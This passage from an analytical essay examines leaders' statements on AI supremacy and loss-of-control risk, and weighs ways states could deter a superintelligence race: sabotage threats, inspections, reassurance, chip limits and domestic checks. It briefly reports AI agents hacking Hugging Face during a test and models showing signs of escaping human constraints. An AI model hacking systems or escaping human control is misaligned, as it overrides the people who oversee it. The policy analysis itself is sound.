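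These texts don't claim world supremacy. But officials edit Xi's speeches before publishing them, and as leader of the country in second place, he has good reason to sound modest. It's also unclear what he means by risk. Chinese officials often use "controllable" for technology that foreigners cannot cut off and for content that the party can censor, as well as for machines that people can control.

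A November 2026 essay in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, was much more direct. *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* warned that the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk in so authoritative an outlet. *Qiushi* prints what the leadership is willing to have its officials read, so the essay is good evidence that the idea is now respectable in Beijing, but weaker evidence about Xi, because he did not write it.

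### Warnings from countries without a project to stop

Other leaders spoke about losing control of AI at the UN General Assembly in September 2026. Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*, summarizes the week. A UN-backed scientific panel warned that safeguards were "unravelling" after AI agents hacked the model-sharing company Hugging Face during an OpenAI test. The same day, 22 countries led by Finland and Norway declared that AI must stay under human control. Secretary-General António Guterres called for "responsible pacing", and Presidents Emmanuel Macron of France and Alexander Stubb of Finland pressed for stronger controls. Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI. Aguirre heads the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a halt to the most dangerous AI work, so he had a reason to stress how many leaders agreed with him.

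On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, said nations should agree that humans must always keep control of AI. In *We need to draw a line in the sand*, his office reported his warning that AI might soon start improving itself without human direction. Burnham plans to use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight and independent checks.

These warnings may well be sincere, but the speakers give up little by making them. Finland and Norway have no superintelligence project to abandon, and Segal doubts that middle powers could ever catch up if AI starts to improve itself. For them, a pause by those in the lead would remove a danger and narrow the gap. Burnham has more at stake, because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, but he has indicated that international principles should come before a British AI law. Fear of losing control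 is clearly common among heads of government, but it is least visible in the public statements of the leader whose country has most of the chips.

### How the statements score

| Statement | Means lasting world supremacy? | Admits a risk of catastrophe? | Accepts it for the prize? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Putin, 2017 | Yes, but wants nobody to have it | Only vaguely | No |
| US-China commission, 2024 | Unclear | No | No |
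| Xi, April 2025 | No | Only vaguely | No |
| Vance, May 2025 | Fears it from China | Yes | Undecided |
| AI Action Plan, July 2025 | Mostly markets and standards | Lesser dangers only | No |
| Hegseth, January 2026 | Military superiority | Lesser dangers only | Yes, for those dangers |
| Trump, September 2026 | Unclear | No | No |
| 22 countries, September 2026 | No | By implication | No |
| *Qiushi*, November 2026 | No | Yes | No |
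| Burnham, November 2026 | No | Yes | No |

None of the ten meets all three conditions. Some of the entries are debatable. Reading "wins" as world rule, for example, would change Trump's first answer, but he would still meet only one of the three. The leaders who talk about catastrophe don't say they want supremacy, and catastrophe comes up least among those who talk most about winning.

A leader's silence about accepting such risks is mildly reassuring at best. Suppose that 5% of leaders would accept a large chance of catastrophe for supremacy, and that one in ten of those would ever say so in public. If a leader hasn't said so, the chance that he would accept that risk falls only from 5% to about 4.5%. A plain statement of all three kinds would be alarming, but we would expect not to find one whether or not a leader would take the risk.

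### Whether China is racing

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI policy at Cambridge, has argued in a passage quoted by Rendall and colleagues that the narrative of a China bent on superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Some of these actors probably believe it. Others may be exaggerating, since much of the lobbying comes from technology companies that want fewer rules and more public money. Rendall and colleagues compare this with earlier cases in which groups with inside information and something to gain overstated a foreign threat. They add that neither the United States nor China yet shows the secrecy and strict technology controls of the nuclear arms race.

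Industry reactions to the Action Plan fit this account. The American Presidency Project's archive includes an endorsement from the American Edge Project, an advocacy group that Facebook helped start. The group urged haste because China has had a national plan for AI leadership since 2017. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta has also supported "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals".

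There is evidence on the other side. China's 2017 plan does aim for first place in AI. Segal describes China's policy of "military-civil fusion", which speeds AI and other technologies from companies to the army. Eddie Wu, the head of Alibaba, said in September 2025 that his company was working toward artificial superintelligence, and the founder of DeepSeek has long said that his goal is AGI. Leaders would also be unlikely to mention a secret state project in speeches.

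Most of this shows that China wants to lead in AI and to have a modern army, which is consistent with Ó hÉigeartaigh's view. The company statements are more of a problem for him, though American executives made similar promises for years before Washington took any interest in superintelligence. What China would do with more chips is hardest to judge. It has a fifth of America's computing power, too little for the largest training runs, so its government might act much the same whether or not it wanted to reach superintelligence first. Its restraint so far is therefore weak evidence of what it wants. *Qiushi*'s new interest in an intelligence explosion could lead to caution or to a race, since a government has to take superintelligence seriously before it can want either.

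### Words set against policy

Policies require more sacrifice than speeches, so they should be better evidence of what a government's leaders believe. The American record is mixed. Since 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China, as one would expect of a country that fears being overtaken. But it has repeatedly loosened the rules, and in December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers in return for a share of the revenue. Rendall and colleagues take this as a sign that Washington is not racing consistently. A president who thought the winner of the AI race would rule the world would be unlikely to sell the runner-up the main thing it lacks. Supporters of the sales answer that they keep China dependent on American technology, but that aim suits a contest for markets far better than one for supremacy.

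China's response was just as hard to reconcile with an all-out race. In January 2026 Reuters reported that Chinese customs officials had orders not to let the H200 in. Beijing seems to have cared more about its own chipmakers than about a quick gain in computing power.

The Trump administration has moved in both directions on AI safety. Early in 2025 it set out to dismiss newly hired government staff, who included most federal employees working on AI. But in June 2026 Trump signed an order for a voluntary scheme that gives the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. The same month, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, and did not allow their return until 1 July. An October 2026 Lawfare analysis, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, describes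 the result as licensing in practice.

Three months before Trump said that critics were raising things that won't happen, his officials had stopped two models. They used export controls, which are meant to keep technology out of foreign hands, so they may have worried more about foreigners misusing the models than about anyone losing control of them. Even so, the episode shows that a government can dismiss the danger in public and still act on some version of it, and an analyst who had read only the speeches would have underestimated Washington's caution.

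China has required companies to register public AI services and assess their security since 2023, though the rules mostly concern political content. In *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, Garekar (2026) contrasts China's pursuit of its own AI governance with a divided and inactive US Congress. Garekar expects neither major American safety laws nor global cooperation before a serious incident.

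### What talk of winning does to a rival

Foreign leaders have to guess what "dominance" means, and a cautious one will assume the worst, even if the people who say it mean little more than market share. In September 2026, according to Hsiao, Chinese state media described the proposed slowdown as an American containment strategy. The American executives who proposed it wanted partly to make the rivalry safer, but to Beijing, a freeze while the United States was ahead could look like a way to keep China permanently in second place.

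Leaders' talk of dominance can end a rival's restraint without changing anyone's fear of AI. In an earlier example, a state that valued losing the race at −1 would pause only if it saw at least a 44% chance that its rival would pause too. If it valued losing at −5, it needed a 71% chance. A Chinese leader who put the chance of an American pause at 60% would hold back in the first case and race in the second. American speeches about unchallenged dominance could be enough to move him to the second case by making losing seem worse, and they would also make him doubt that the chance of an American pause is as high as 60%.

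The same speeches could put Chinese leaders in a loss frame by leading them to measure China against America's lead instead of China's own past. Rendall and colleagues have a similar concern. They warn that even if China is not racing now, it may feel compelled to race if the idea that there is a race becomes widely accepted.

Such rhetoric also affects the speaker's own country. Vance's description of Americans enslaved to Chinese AI makes almost any risk seem worth taking, and a president who has told voters that the winner wins everything will find it harder to persuade them to accept an agreement in which nobody wins. Chinese warnings about losing control of AI should make an agreement easier, since they give Washington a reason to believe that Beijing would also pause. But Trump already describes the slowdown as a scheme that benefits China, and someone who believes that may see a party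 journal essay urging caution as more proof.

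## Deterring a leader who does not fear losing control

When a rival leader does not fear losing control of AI, other governments can still change what he expects from a bid for superintelligence. They can make the project likely to fail, threaten something else he values, make holding back more attractive, or reduce what he would gain from success. They can also restrict the project itself, which works without changing his mind. Each measure suits some of the five kinds of leader better than others, and a few could make a desperate leader more dangerous.

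### Making the project likely to fail

MAIM relies mainly on denial, which does not require the leader to fear AI. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND doubt that it would deter. In a passage that Hendrycks and Khoja quote, they argue that a state loses its program whether it halts the project or suffers sabotage, so halting is essentially as bad. If they are right, the threat of sabotage gives a leader little reason to halt.

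A small addition to the single gamble shows when this objection holds. As before, the leader values catastrophe at 0, supremacy at 1 and holding back at r, and p is the chance that an undisturbed project ends in catastrophe. Let q be the chance that rivals stop the project first, and k how much worse that is for the leader than holding back. He goes ahead if:

(1 − q) × (1 − p − r) > q × k

If k is zero, as the objection implies, a leader who would otherwise make the bid is deterred only if sabotage is certain. If k is larger, because failure wastes a fortune or humiliates him, a lower chance of sabotage is enough. The table shows the chance needed to deter each of three leaders from earlier examples. Two of them put the risk of losing control at 20%, and the other puts it at 2%.

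| Leader | Sabotage that deters if k is 0.05 | Sabotage that deters if k is 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary values, thinks the danger small | 59% | 26% |
| Seeks dominance, values the present at 2/3 | 73% | 40% |
| Seeks dominance, values the present at 0.2 | 92% | 75% |

Denial works best on a leader who thinks AI is safe, since he does not greatly need supremacy. Deterring a risk-acceptant leader would take higher figures than deterring someone with the same values but no taste for risk. For a leader gambling for resurrection, k is close to zero because he expects to lose power even if he holds back. A leader in a loss frame may be almost as hard to deter, since a slightly larger loss feels much like the one he already has.

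Hendrycks and Khoja reply that threats of sabotage are useful even against a rival who races "at all costs". Other states could begin with mild interference and signal that worse would follow. To give the rival a reason to choose safer methods, they could reserve their gravest threats for the most dangerous ones, above all an intelligence recursion. The rival would also have to divert money from research to protecting the project. If he fortified it and refused to negotiate, other states would know his intentions and could justify stronger action. Hendrycks and Khoja doubt that any state that foresaw all this would race at all costs.

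Most of that reply is about slowing or steering a determined rival, which is worth doing but is not deterrence. It also shows how other states could raise k by making a failed bid worse for the leader than halting early. However, the stronger action it ends with could mean war, and a leader who accepts a large risk of losing control may also accept the risk of war.

David Abecassis doubts that sabotage would do more than delay a project. In *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, he writes that developers can restore an earlier version of a damaged model and that their hardware is spread among many operators. In the tabletop exercises he has seen, the two sides commonly sabotaged each other's projects and both kept advancing, but more slowly. He thinks delay is too weak a deterrent for a state that sees world dominance or its own survival at stake.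 Rivals would then have to threaten to punish that state by hitting targets unrelated to AI, which is more likely to escalate. Hendrycks and Khoja are more confident, partly because they think a powerful state could block the supply of advanced chips for months or years.

Delays caused by sabotage matter more to a leader who expects a coup than to one who seeks dominance. The leader who seeks dominance can wait another year, but the one who expects a coup has no reason to start a project that sabotage would delay until after the coup.

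### Red lines that rivals can see

Rivals have to notice a project in time to stop it. Abecassis argues that a recursion makes a poor red line because it comes so late. AI systems take over research gradually, so a state can advance in small steps, none of which seems to justify an attack. Developers often cannot predict what a new model will be able to do, and its abilities can grow after training. MAIM's supporters expect the threat of sabotage to lead states to accept inspections, but Abecassis finds this circular, since a state needs inspections to know when to carry out the threat.

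Jason Ross Arnold's *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) lists four difficulties with monitoring a rival's AI progress. Chips and datacenters are imperfect signs of progress, a breakthrough may come too fast for spies to report it, the work takes place in many laboratories, and spying can cause a crisis. His example is the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose January 2025 R1 model surprised senior American officials because it owed much to better algorithms. An intelligence service could miss a real bid for superintelligence, or mistake a large order of chips for one. Arnold fears that each side would want to strike first because it would know that the other might strike on such unreliable evidence.

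Hendrycks and Khoja answer that deterrence can work without precise red lines. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They have not said how destructive it would have to be, and no rival has tested them by taking down the power grid. This reply is fair if the leader is cautious. But an ambiguous line is less likely to restrain a leader who enjoys risk or is confident of success, because he can read it as permission.

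Delaney has estimated how likely the whole arrangement is to slow AI development by at least six months. He casts the United States as the builder and China as the saboteur, and combines three judgments:

- There is about a 70% chance that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence.
- If so, there is about a 60% chance that China will delay American AI by six months or more through sabotage.
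- If it does, there is about a 60% chance that the United States will back down rather than risk a world war.

Together these give about 25%. The figures are one analyst's judgment, but they help show how much depends on who is in charge. The third depends on the American public being averse to war and the government answering to it, and Delaney allows that militarists might prevail. If a president who sought dominance had only a 20% chance of backing down, the total would fall to about 8%. It would probably fall further, since China is less likely to attack if it expects the United States to escalate. MAIM therefore works best when the state threatening sabotage has a bold leader and the state building AI has a cautious one, and a government cannot arrange for both.

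### Threats to the leader and his circle

Threats to punish a leader after an AI project ends are especially weak. If the project succeeds, its owner may be too strong to punish, and if people lose control of the AI, further punishment hardly matters. The threatened harm therefore has to come while the project is still under way, and the leader has to care about it.

American nuclear planners faced a similar question about what to threaten. In 1980 President Carter signed a directive that put more emphasis on targeting Soviet leaders, their means of control and their armed forces, in the belief that Soviet leaders valued these most. To deter a leader from pursuing superintelligence, a rival could threaten his export income, his family's money abroad or the foreign technology that his security services use. Such threats should deter a dominance-seeking leader who is comfortable in office,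 because he has a good deal to lose before superintelligence could give him dominance.

For a risk-acceptant leader, the certainty of a penalty matters more than its severity. He prefers a 10% chance of losing everything to the certain loss of a tenth of what he has, so a modest penalty that he is sure to suffer should deter him more than a severe one he might escape. Many threats are poorly suited to deterring him because they combine a severe penalty with real doubt about whether anyone will impose it.

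The threat of punishment does little to deter a leader who is gambling for resurrection, but his colleagues may be easier to influence. A finance minister who could keep his fortune under the next government has no reason to risk it on the leader's last gamble. But the punishment must spare those who help stop the project, since people who expect to be punished whatever they do may decide their best hope is that the leader wins.

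### Reassurance and a way out

Some leaders would race mainly because they fear what a rival would do with superintelligence, and a promise of restraint from that rival could reduce their fear if they believed it. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not threaten their survival even if it had the power to do so. It identifies two main obstacles. The penalty for breaking such a promise may look large today but trivial to a state that is about to dominate the world. A country's intentions can also change, because new people take office or because the prospect of overwhelming power changes those already in it.

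These obstacles weaken most of the usual ways of showing good faith. Public promises rely on voters or other countries to punish a leader who breaks them, but voters may not mind if their country gains, and other countries may no longer be able to punish anyone. Spending money to prove peaceful intentions doesn't help either, because an aggressive state has even more to gain from avoiding an attack and would spend the same amount. Patell and Guest see more promise in an escrow, in which the United States would hand over assets and recover them only if it kept its word, though the assets might have to be enormous.

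The strongest guarantee would be AI that could not or would not help its owner destroy another state. Delaney suggests writing such a rule into the documents that specify how American models should behave, and requiring the models to block any successor that lacks the rule. But developers cannot yet make AI refuse such requests reliably, and anyone who holds a model's weights can cheaply undo the training that makes it refuse. Foreign governments would also need to know that no secret system existed.

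Hendrycks and Khoja conclude that states cannot trust a rival with superintelligence. Patell and Guest answer that trust need not be complete. Suppose a Chinese leader sees a 50% chance that superintelligence can bring a decisive advantage, a 60% chance that the United States will get it, and a 50% chance that the United States would then destroy his government. The overall chance that his government is destroyed this way is 15%. If a preventive war would be certain to prevent that outcome and a tenth as bad for him, he will attack when the overall chance is above 10%. Assurances that halve the last of his three estimates, from 50% to 25%, lower the overall chance to 7.5%, so he will not attack.

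Reassurance should help most with a leader who believes his country is losing, especially if the leading country also shares medicines, computing power or a say in setting the rules. Such a leader may care about status as much as these benefits. He can count a pause as a gain if the agreement treats his country as an equal, but the same terms would confirm his loss if they were presented as a concession from the winner. A leader who wants supremacy for its own sake will probably accept the assurances and keep developing AI.

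A leader who takes great risks because he expects to lose power otherwise needs a personal way out, such as a safe retirement or asylum abroad. The history of cornered regimes suggests that the offer must depend on his restraint and that he must believe it. Such an offer may also let a criminal go free, and other leaders may learn that they can gain immunity by starting a dangerous AI project.

### A smaller prize

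In the model by Roussel and colleagues, when the winner's advantage, W, is 1, equally capable states will join a pause only if the harm from catastrophe, C, is at least about 1.6. Cutting W to 0.7 lowers that threshold to about 0.8. An earlier example compared a leader whose C was 5 with one who valued supremacy five times as much, so his C was 1. The second leader would refuse to join a pause when W is 1 but would join if W fell to 0.7 for him.

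But W may not fall that far for the second leader. Suppose other states promise the loser of the race benefits worth 0.3 to either leader. That is 30% of what winning is worth to the first leader, but only 6% of what it is worth to the second. The second leader's W is then 0.94 and his threshold about 1.4, so he still races. Making supremacy harder to attain would do more to deter him. If winning could bring only ordinary prosperity, and he valued that no more than the first leader did, his C would also be 5 and he would join.

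Secure nuclear forces are the most obvious way to limit what the winner of an AI race could gain. James Fearon argues in Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) that even very advanced AI could not give a state much confidence in a disarming first strike. Nobody could test such a strike in real conditions, and the defender could use decoys, move its launchers at random, cut its command systems off from outside networks and deliver bombs without missiles. So a state far ahead in AI still could not safely conquer a nuclear power, and would have limited ability to coerce one.

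Karl Mueller stresses in the same collection that leaders' beliefs matter more here than the facts. To discourage a Chinese bid for supremacy, an American president would need Chinese leaders to believe that American submarines would survive it. The president would also benefit if Chinese leaders trusted their own submarines, because they would then have less reason to fear an American lead. Patell and Guest point out that the United States sometimes designed its Cold War forces for stability rather than to win a nuclear war.

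Frelinger and Mueller (2026) apply similar thinking to AI in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*. They want the United States to prepare counters to an adversary's AI-enabled weapons and make its own AI industry more resilient, without trying to win the AI race or slow it down. Reducing what an adversary can gain from AI should influence every kind of leader except perhaps one gambling for resurrection, who may need only enough success to impress his generals.

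### Limits, inspections and people who can refuse

Limits on advanced chips and large datacenters can stop a project whatever its leader wants or believes. Abecassis prefers them to late red lines because outsiders can see a chip factory or a large concentration of computing power long before anyone trains a dangerous model. The limits would also delay some of AI's benefits. Export controls can keep most states out of the race, but the United States and China already have large AI industries, so their leaders would have to agree to limits on themselves. A leader who seeks dominance is unlikely to agree unless he thinks he would lose the race.

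Inspections would help enforce limits by giving other states more time to respond. Suppose inspectors have a 30% chance each month of discovering a secret project. They would have a 51% chance of discovering a two-month project and an 88% chance of discovering a six-month one. Limits on chips could add those four months by forcing a cheater to use less hardware. If rivals could then stop four out of five of the projects they discovered, the overall chance of failure would rise from 41% to 71%. In the earlier table, this would deter the less extreme of the two dominance-seeking leaders if k were 0.2, but not the more extreme one.

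Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe explain in the collection by Kreps and colleagues why such inspections would be hard to negotiate. Civilian and military AI are often nearly identical, so inspections thorough enough to tell them apart would also reveal commercial and military secrets. Vaynman and Volpe suggest a cartel of leading states and companies that would require military AI to carry recognizable marks or use separate hardware. Companies would have a reason to join if members got government contracts and outsiders lost access to valuable markets. Such a cartel might help with weapons, but a superintelligence project could look civilian until very late in its development.

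Inspections could do the most to deter a leader who thinks the danger of losing control is small, because none of the other measures corrects his mistake. If foreign experts found the same fault in several countries' AI systems, he would find it harder to dismiss their warnings as a rival's trick.

Domestic checks work through the people a leader depends on. A law could require several officials to agree before a training run above a certain size, or let engineers halt a run without asking a superior. Such checks might stop any of the five. They work best if a country sets them up before it has a reckless leader, because he will try to replace anyone who might refuse. Foreign governments can encourage these checks but can rarely impose them.

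Urgency can weaken these checks even in a democracy. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes another RAND exercise, in which participants who thought AGI would give the first mover an advantage recommended more aggressive responses, which would have meant bypassing the government's normal processes. A belief in a large first-mover advantage can therefore increase the temptation to race while keeping people who might have resisted it out of the decision.

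### When pressure makes a leader desperate

A leader under enough pressure may attack his rivals' projects instead of giving up his own. Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, judge the probability of such a war low in absolute terms. They think a state is more likely to start one to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival's. According to a later version of their study, quoted in *Import AI 430* (Clark, 2025), leaders "might roll the iron dice" only if they believed that AGI was about to leave them permanently at the mercy of enemies committed to their destruction, and that force could prevent this without a general war.

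Talk of regime change strengthens the first belief. Threats of retaliation weaken the second, but Karl Mueller, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, warns that such threats are less credible against attacks that a state can deny carrying out, such as cyberattacks. Hendrycks and Khoja note that a country with a weak AI program, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their best models. Strong security could remove those hopes. Rendall and colleagues add that an AI race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to become a war.

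Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor is a warning that cutting off a vital supply can provoke a war. In the summer of 1941 the United States, hoping to restrain Japanese expansion, froze Japanese assets and cut off the exports that supplied most of Japan's oil. Japan's leaders saw their reserves running down and thought their chances in a war would only get worse, and in December they attacked a country with a far larger economy. A cutoff of chips is less severe, because a country can live without advanced AI much longer than its navy can sail without fuel. But a leader who believed that superintelligence would soon decide his country's fate might see a chip cutoff much as Japan's leaders saw the loss of oil.

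Pressure can raise the risk that a leader who cares only about office will accept. Under the earlier formula, the highest risk of losing control he accepts is g × (1 − h)/h, where g is the chance that the project saves him and h is his chance of keeping office if he holds back. If g is 5% and h is 50%, his limit is 5%. Suppose that sabotage halves g and sanctions halve h. His limit rises to 7.5%, even though the project is half as likely to save him, because he is now much less likely to keep office if he holds back. Sabotage alone would have lowered the limit to 2.5%.

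The safest pressure is therefore aimed at the project and does not threaten the leader's position if he holds back. Sanctions should end when the project ends, and the states imposing them should say so in advance. They also need to offer any assurance or way out early, because a leader who already thinks they want him dead is unlikely to believe them.

The same conflict arises over how to protect datacenters. MAIM works only if projects remain vulnerable, so Hendrycks and Khoja advise against fortifying datacenters in ways that rivals could see as a drastic escalation. Burdette and Demelash, as Clark quotes them, recommend dispersing and hardening datacenters so that a preventive attack would achieve less. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* also prioritizes resilience, along with mutual promises not to attack each other's AI. He expects superintelligence to emerge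 gradually and unevenly, so that no single moment would justify a war. Fortification makes datacenters safer from a desperate laggard, but it also protects the project of a leader who seeks supremacy. It is therefore the better choice only if a frightened rival is a greater danger than a reckless builder.

A government seldom knows whether a leader is ambitious or desperate, because profiles often mistake one for the other. Suppose harsh pressure lowers the chance of a reckless act from 30% to 10% if the leader is ambitious, but raises it from 20% to 60% if he is desperate. Pressure then reduces the overall danger only if the chance that he is desperate is below one in three. Secure nuclear forces, domestic checks and conditional exits depend much less on judging the leader correctly, so they are a sensible place to start.

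The table gives a rough judgment of how well each measure should work on each kind of leader. Nobody has tried most of these measures on an AI project.

| Measure | Seeks dominance | Accepts risk | In a loss frame | Gambling for resurrection | Thinks the danger small |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threat to disable the project | Good if failure is likely and costly | Fair, needs near-certain failure | Weak | Weak, unless delay outlasts his deadline | Good |
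| Threats to what he and his circle value | Good while he is secure | Fair if the penalty is certain | Risky | Weak on him, fair on his circle | Good |
| Reassurance and shared benefits | Weak | Fair if he races from fear | Good | Weak | Fair if he races from fear |
| Personal exit | Weak | Weak | Fair | Good if it depends on restraint | Unnecessary |
| Smaller winner's advantage | Good if supremacy looks unattainable | Good | Good | Fair | Good |
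| Limits on chips and datacenters | Good, but he may refuse them | Good | Good, but may provoke an attack | Good, but may provoke an attack | Good |
| Inspections | Fair, give others time | Fair, give others time | Good if they show rivals have paused | Fair, give others time | Good, may correct his estimate |
| Domestic checks | Good if already in place | Good if already in place | Good if already in place | Good if colleagues can survive his fall | Good if staff know the danger |
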